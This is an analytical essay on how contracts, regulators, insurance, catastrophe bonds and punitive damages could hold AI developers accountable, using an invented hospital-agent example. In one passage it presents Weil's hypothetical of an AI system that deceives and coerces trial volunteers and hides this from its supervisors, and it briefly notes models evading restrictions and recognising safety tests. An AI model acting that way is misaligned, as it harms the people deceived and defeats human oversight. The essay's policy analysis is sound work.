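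OMB's label also applies to requirements about truthfulness and political neutrality, so an agency that cares about leaks should label the leak rate too. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the administration's efforts to use the Act for its policy and political goals. A developer might reasonably worry more about being accused of political bias than of unsafe behaviour.

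### Europe's model clauses

European public buyers can use a voluntary template, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which turns many of the EU AI Act's requirements into contract terms. A lighter version covers AI that is not high-risk. The Commission calls the text a working document that does not reflect its official position.

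The clauses have a space for the parties to record the level of accuracy the system must achieve, where a public hospital could enter a maximum leak rate. They leave liability to the rest of the contract, so the hospital would still have to negotiate what the supplier pays if the system exceeds that rate.

Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, criticised an earlier version of the clauses for carrying the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts. The clauses may still spread to private contracts. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as increasingly a source of best practice for private companies, so a small customer can cite them when a developer calls its requests unusual.

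### Laws that apply without a contract

Several laws penalise false or unsafe products and statements even if the developer promised nothing in a contract:

| Law | Who can bring a case | What the developer could owe | Would it cover a false leak rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission | Usually nothing at first, but penalties for breaking a later order | Probably |
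| US Securities Act, on share offerings | People who bought the shares | The fall in the share price | Only if the offering document repeats it and it matters to investors |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals | Their full loss | Only if the leak causes a recognised injury |

**Deceptive claims.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive. It also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, tests found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado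 had to stop making unsupported claims but paid no fine.

That outcome is typical because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use its main route to court to recover customers' money. Private customers cannot sue under the federal law, but many states have similar laws that allow them to.

The FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms offer so little. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents not previously public. By mid-October the agency had demanded documents about recent safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). CBS News also covered the demands in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

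Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company pitched its planned share offering to investors. An inquiry doesn't mean either company broke the law. But unlike a customer deciding whether to sign a contract, the FTC can compel a developer to hand over internal records.

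**Statements to investors.** A company that offers shares to the public in the United States is liable if its registration statement, the document it files for the offering, contains a materially false statement. It is liable even for an honest mistake, so the rule works much like a flat warranty. The risks listed in the registration statement resemble a disclosure schedule. For example, Anthropic's warning that its insurance might not cover a severe incident makes it harder for an investor to claim later that the company concealed that risk.

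Outside a securities offering, investors usually have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. Courts also dismiss claims based on vague assurances. In Singh v. Cigna (2019), a federal appeals court held that an insurer's statements about its commitment to legal compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. A suit based on a developer's statement that it "takes safety seriously" would probably fail for the same reason.

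This law compensates investors for the fall in their shares' value, not for harm to anyone else. If a false safety claim caused a disaster but the share price recovered, investors might get little and the victims would get nothing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A leak of a thousand patient records would fall far below these thresholds.

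The law excuses a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is similar to a constructive-knowledge qualifier, because a developer that had skipped obvious tests would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable.

The penalty applies only to large developers and is small compared with what a false claim might earn. If a false statement about weapons risk helped a developer win an extra $150 million in contracts, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the attorney general was certain to find out. The publicity might be a stronger deterrent. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a victim cannot use it to claim compensation.

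New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, but it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. It leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

**Product liability in Europe.** The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without having a contract or proving carelessness, and the manufacturer cannot disclaim this liability in its terms. If the hospital agent booked the wrong operation, the patient might be able to claim from the agent's developer and from the company whose defective model the agent used.

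The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so an ambitious safety claim could raise the standard. They can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. These rules on evidence might help a hospital suing on a warranty, but they do not apply to warranty claims.

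In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. More importantly for the hospital example, the directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover a loss of privacy by itself, so patients would have to rely on data protection law for an ordinary leak. The directive protects only individuals, so the hospital group could not claim under it.

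### Commitments that a developer can change alone

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

Anthropic could make this change because the policy was its own. Under the earlier version, its board could approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to protect the company's public mission. Customers had no vote and received no compensation, and their contracts did not mention the pause.

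Suppose a developer had made a covenant with a large customer to pause under the same conditions. It could still have decided to continue, but the customer could then have claimed damages or asked a court to enforce the promise. To avoid that, the developer would have had to negotiate the customer's consent first, and might have had to offer something in return.

But the customer would struggle to prove damages. A hospital loses nothing measurable when a developer trains its next model too early, and may benefit from a better agent. Courts are also reluctant to supervise a company's research. A pause covenant would therefore need a remedy that does not depend on the customer's loss, such as a right to cancel the contract and receive a refund, or a veto held by an independent body.

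SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework more binding than a voluntary policy but less binding than a covenant. California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its published framework, but the developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with this law and describes its broader policy as voluntary. Even if the pause had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it without the state's permission, provided it explained why.

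Anthropic's reason for the change is a serious argument for flexibility. A promise made in 2023 rested on guesses about how rivals and governments would behave, and some of those guesses were wrong. Technical promises also become outdated; for example, a covenant to run a particular safety test would be nearly useless once models could recognise the test. But a developer with a thousand customers might need all of them to sign a replacement, and some would presumably refuse until the developer paid them.

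A commitment to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the developer, most obviously by letting competitors get ahead. A developer that can withdraw the commitment under competitive pressure has promised little more than to pause when it wants to. Meanwhile, employees, investors and regulators may have trusted the developer more because of the commitment.

Better drafting could reduce this conflict. If a developer would pause only while its main rivals did the same, it could write that condition into the promise, though an agreement with the rivals might raise competition-law problems. It could also promise to delay any policy change by 90 days. That would give the hospital group time to look for another supplier and regulators time to respond, without tying the developer to an outdated policy forever.

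### Whether liability makes developers say less

Developers may react to liability by publishing less. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI report in their system cards goes beyond what customer contracts require. If every sentence could lead to a lawsuit, their lawyers would cut many sentences and make the rest vaguer. Customers and researchers would lose information that is useful even without a guarantee.

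The effect should be strongest on claims that a model is safe, and losing some unsupported reassurance would do little harm. An admission that a model sometimes evades restrictions lowers a customer's expectations, so it is unlikely to help show that the developer misled anyone. But admissions also prove that the developer knew about a fault, which could help someone injured by it, so a cautious lawyer might want to remove them too.

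Disclosure laws limit how much safety information a developer can withhold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and its good-faith exception protects summaries that were reasonable but turn out to be wrong. No similar law requires a developer to publish how often an AI agent used in a hospital leaks information.

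For that claim, the contract can name the few sentences of the system card that the developer warrants and leave out the rest. The developer can then keep publishing its doubts and failed tests without turning each one into a promise to the hospital.

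## Losses larger than the developer can pay

If a developer owes more under a warranty than it owns, a court can order it to pay, but nobody can collect the full amount. Economists call such a developer judgment-proof. The problem starts before any loss occurs, because a developer that can lose only what it owns has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that.

Suppose 500 hospital groups use the agent in the invented example, all with the leak warranty. A fault raises every group's leak rate to 1 in 2,000, so the developer owes each group $4 million, or $2 billion in total. The developer is a start-up that has spent most of its fees on computing and has $300 million left. Even if it has no other creditors, each group recovers only $600,000.

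Suppose that such a fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and that the developer could prevent it with $10 million a year of extra testing. The testing would avoid $20 million a year in expected losses, so it is worth the money. But the developer can lose at most $300 million, so the testing saves it only $3 million a year on average, and the developer is better off skipping it.

Stricter liability doesn't increase what a developer can pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law that would make the most advanced developers liable for catastrophes their models cause, however careful they had been. These would include catastrophes with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill's summary doesn't mention any requirement to hold insurance or set money aside, so victims could win more cases without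 being able to collect more money.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could almost certainly pay $20 billion, roughly the most insurance cover any company can buy. He also concludes that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on their investors' willingness to put in more money. His figures date from mid-2025 and probably understate what OpenAI and Anthropic could pay today.

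Trout also concluded, to his own surprise, that developers' inability to pay large damages was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He worries more about the race for market share, and about safety research that benefits rivals as much as the company that pays for it. If he is right, ensuring that developers can pay would help victims more than it would change developers' behaviour.

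Some losses are too large for anyone to pay. Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that a far smaller disaster could bankrupt the developer and cause losses beyond what any plausible insurance policy would cover.

### One fault, 500 claims

Insurance is cheapest when losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 500 hospital groups that use 500 different agents, each with a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs $4 million. The insurer can expect about five claims a year, totaling $20 million. It would receive more than 12 claims only about once in 500 years, so $48 million is enough to pay every claim in almost any year.

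If all 500 groups use the same model, the insurer still pays an average of $20 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. If it costs 5% a year to keep capital available, holding $2 billion adds $200,000 to each group's annual premium, compared with about $4,800 when the faults are unrelated.

The actual charge would be lower if the insurer could also use the same capital to back storm and car policies. Even so, $2 billion is a lot to risk on one company's software. The largest policies Trout found, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. CSIS compares the failure of a widely used model with terrorism or a pandemic, where the usual method of spreading losses across many policyholders doesn't work.

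### How the nuclear industry shares its losses

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Utilities wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now pays for accidents in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
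| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% of the second layer |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The industry's total liability for one accident is therefore about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that no reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so victims of a severe accident might wait more than six years for all the money. No American accident has exhausted the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

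Critics regard the liability limit as a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. In the United States, the limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

The system would be hard to copy for AI because there are few leading developers. If five of them each promised $158 million, their combined $790 million plus $500 million of private insurance would come to $1.29 billion, which is less than the 500 hospital groups' claims. To match the nuclear industry's second layer, each developer would have to promise $3 billion.

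Trout nevertheless wants the government to require something similar. The leading developers would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers told him that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if they refuse. AIUC, where Trout works, did not fund this research.

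The members of a mutual would have a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes. Friedman (2025) makes the same argument for holding AI companies collectively liable for catastrophes. Joint liability would also make more money available for claims, but Weil, replying to a reader of his 2024 article, estimates that it raises the largest recoverable loss by less than a factor of ten.

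The nuclear record supports one of Trout's claims, that insurers can price rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, reactors change far more slowly than AI models, and an insurer can inspect the same reactor for decades.

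Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the nuclear model of limited liability. He argues that the limits are tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe. Nobody yet knows how to do that for AI systems of any level of capability, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the largest losses themselves.

### Trout's plan for government cover

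In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover losses larger than the developer can pay. Anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

The fee would depend on how likely and how costly a disaster is. A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability in a yearly survey. If the experts estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a training run leads to a $500 billion disaster, the fee for that risk would be $50 million.

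Experts might answer carelessly, and developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a particular disaster is above 1 in 10,000. The experts predict on average that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so "yes" scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and "no" scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13.

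This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect more people to say "yes" than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect an honest "yes" to earn the bonus. The argument holds only if the expert also believes most of the others will answer honestly.

Developers would still gain from low fees. Trout suggests either making the bonuses large enough to outweigh that gain or ignoring a developer's answers when the agency sets that developer's fee. Under the second option, a developer could exaggerate the risk of its rivals' models to raise their costs, so Trout would make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers and would fine anyone who colluded.

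The fees would go to safety research through quadratic financing, a matching scheme that directs public money to research that several developers value. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing.

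The plan depends on experts having useful knowledge, because the survey method can reward honest opinions but can't make them correct. If half the experts thought the chance of the $500 billion disaster was 1 in 10,000 and half thought it was 1 in a million, the fee would be about $25 million if it were based on the average estimate, and $500,000 if it were based only on the lower group's.

The method also requires experts to predict one another's answers from their own knowledge, so Trout would ban participants from running similar surveys shortly beforehand. But researchers have already published large surveys of expert opinion on AI disasters, and many leading figures state their estimates in interviews. Predicting the answers may therefore be too easy for the bonus to reveal much.

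Trout criticises the nuclear system's fees because they depended on a plant's power output and so gave its owner no reason to operate it more carefully. His own fee could have the same fault if it depended mainly on computing power. For the fee to reward care, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, which most outside experts can't see.

Fee money spent on research isn't available for victims, so taxpayers would have to fund compensation after a disaster. If humanity went extinct, there would be no compensation, and the fee would act only as a tax on risk. That may still be worthwhile, because the developer would have to pay before it trained the model.

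Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest a simpler source for some of the numbers. Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate what it would cost them. This year's scenario combined a plane crash into data centres in Virginia with an attack on a cloud provider. Carpenter et al. propose a similar exercise for AI disasters and point out that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. This exercise would help the agency estimate the damage from a disaster. The agency would still need Trout's survey, or something like it, to estimate the probability, because insurers in the Treasury's exercise don't estimate how likely the attack is.

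### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake losses to investors. The investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. The fund holds the full amount of the bond from the start, so the money is there when a payment is due.

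In 2025, Tomei, Jain and Franklin suggested in *AI Governance through Markets* that large AI incidents might create a market for such bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates a price. It assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand a further 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, for taking an unfamiliar risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. Five large developers paying $10 million each a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

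That would pay at most a quarter of the 500 hospital groups' claims. At the same prices, covering the full $2 billion would cost $200 million to $280 million a year, or $400,000 to $560,000 per group. Daniel Reti, who co-wrote the proposal, runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*, so he has an interest in the market he describes.

Developers with better safety ratings would pay less interest. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the failures of current AI systems, with interest rates that depend on a system's expected effects and how predictably it behaves. In both designs, a careless developer would pay for the risk before any disaster happened.

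The hardest part is specifying when the fund pays:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the developer to pay | Matches what the developer owes | May take years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more resources than a set limit | Pays quickly | May not match anyone's actual loss |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Avoids disputes about which developer was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

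Leung and colleagues argue that AI catastrophe bonds don't exist because there is no accepted trigger for them. A measurable event such as an outage may be a poor trigger because it can cause little insured loss, and a costly fault may occur without one. Investors also have reason to hesitate because a disaster big enough to trigger the bond would probably lower the value of any AI shares they owned. Trout and colleagues add that these bonds cannot replace setting standards and auditing developers.

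AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers. The fund would move money into escrow when someone detected a specified technical failure, and release it after a court confirmed that the developer was liable. Victims would still have to wait for the court, but the developer's failure would have financial consequences much earlier.

### Weil's charge for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for a possible catastrophe when a smaller, related accident happens. In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each.

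Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. If a jury also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would have the court add that amount as punitive damages, which works out to $20 million per victim.

His article *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a general formula for each victim's share:

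S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss that the developer could compensate. EP measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is related to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of the catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce the chance of the catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average EP over all the injuries.

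In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, CP is $100,000, CT is $10 million and the last fraction is 1, which gives $20 million. This assumes that the smaller accident was certain to happen. If there was only a 10% chance that the system's faults would show up in such an accident, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer only $200 million on average. To charge for the full risk, the court would have to award $20 billion, and the developer might be judgment-proof again.

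Weil accepts that his plan works badly if small warnings are rare. He also acknowledges that developers might prevent the warnings without reducing the larger danger, so the formula gives much weight to how closely the two are related. A jury would have to estimate that relationship and the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

The legal obstacles are also serious. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and rarely award them for breach of contract, so the hospital group could not simply add them to its warranty claim. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. He thinks state courts could change the rules on malice but that legislation is more likely.

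Trout objects that juries' estimates of the risk would vary wildly, and that developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that a regulator also has to estimate the risk, and without evidence from an accident. That is fair, but a regulator can revise its estimate the following year, while a developer may not survive losing a $2 billion case.

### Payment when a claim proves false

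A warranty could make the developer pay before a disaster happens, because a breach occurs as soon as the warranted statement is false. The contract could require a payment when the agent fails an independent audit, or when someone discovers that the developer hid a test result or switched off a promised safeguard. The developer would still have money at that point, and nobody would have to estimate the cost of a disaster.

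Suppose a developer has assets of $5 billion and spends $10 million a year on a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Without the filter, the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster would be 0.1 percentage points higher, so the filter prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so the filter reduces its own expected losses by only $5 million a year, and the developer would gain financially by switching the filter off.

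If an auditor has a 50% chance of catching this within the year, any payment above $20 million, only 0.4% of the developer's assets, removes the gain.

The Department of Energy reimburses the contractors that run its nuclear sites for all of their liability for accidents, so damages alone would give them little reason to be careful. But the department can fine them for breaking safety rules, according to the Congressional Research Service.

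### The rule against penalties

A private contract can't just copy those fines. Courts award damages to compensate for a loss, and they refuse to enforce a clause whose purpose is to punish. American courts generally ask whether the agreed sum was a reasonable estimate of the likely or actual loss, particularly where the loss is hard to prove. For business contracts, California courts consider whether the sum was reasonable when the parties signed.

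English courts are more flexible. In the joined cases of Cavendish v Makdessi and ParkingEye v Beavis (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum due on breach was out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. It upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the charge kept spaces available for other drivers, even though the car park's operator had lost nothing directly.

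The hospital group could make a court more likely to enforce an agreed payment by basing it on the group's own likely costs. Suppose both sides expect that three months without the data filter would cause 50 extra leaks, costing $250,000, and that checking old sessions would cost another $50,000. A court would probably enforce a payment of $300,000. The contract should record the calculation and set smaller sums for shorter failures, because a single large sum for every breach looks like a punishment. If all 500 hospital groups had this clause, three months without the filter would cost the developer $150 million.

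This method doesn't suit the filter against weapons. A hospital loses nothing measurable when that filter is off, so an American court would probably treat a $20 million payment to the hospital as a penalty. The parties or a legislature would need another method.

**Refunds and price changes.** The contract could set the annual fee at $4 million while the agent has a current audit certificate and $3 million while it doesn't. The hospital group would then pay less for a less certain product, and the rule against penalties generally does not apply to prices. A court might still examine whether an extreme reduction was really a penalty. A refund can't exceed what the customer paid.

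Courts can also treat a private bond that the developer forfeits after a failed audit as a penalty, so using one may not avoid the rule. A bond is safer when a statute requires it. American coal mining companies, for example, must post a bond before they dig, and the regulator can use the money if they fail to restore the land. A similar law could require a developer to post $50 million before releasing a model and to forfeit part of it if a promised safeguard was missing.

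**Statutory fines.** The rule applies only to contracts, so a law can set a fine according to the danger to the public. California's maximum fine of $1 million for false statements about catastrophic risk would be far too low for the developer in this example, which will keep the filter on only if it expects to lose more than $10 million by turning it off.

None of these payments would fund compensation after a disaster. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a guarantee scheme, funded at least partly by the AI industry, for victims who have little chance of winning in court. Forfeited bonds and fines could go into such a fund, though it would be small if developers mostly kept their promises.

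### Who would report a false claim

The hospital group can't tell whether a developer has hidden a test result, and the developer has an incentive to stay silent. An auditor could make unannounced checks of the filter and compare the disclosed results with the test logs. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may be lenient to avoid losing a client. The contract could let an independent body choose the auditor and set the auditor's fee in advance.

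The contract could also reward employees who report a hidden test, much as the False Claims Act rewards whistleblowers. An engineer who received 10% of a $20 million payment would get $2 million. That could encourage false accusations, so the reward should depend on the logs rather than the engineer's word.

A more serious danger is that developers would test less, as they might under an actual-knowledge qualifier. If a developer sees a 20% chance that a $100,000 trial will produce a bad result, and a bad result triggers a $2 million payment, the trial's expected cost rises to $500,000.

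The contract should therefore penalise concealment much more heavily than failure. Suppose the developer must pay $2 million if it is caught hiding a bad result, and the chance of being caught is 30%. It expects to lose $600,000 by hiding the result, so it will report it if reporting costs less than that. Charging nothing for a prompt report would be better still, because the developer would then have no reason to avoid the trial. It would only have to fix the fault and let the hospital group leave if it wished.

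But a developer that never tests has no test failures to hide, so the contract would need to require a test before each major update, have an outside tester choose the cases, and treat a missed test like a hidden failure.
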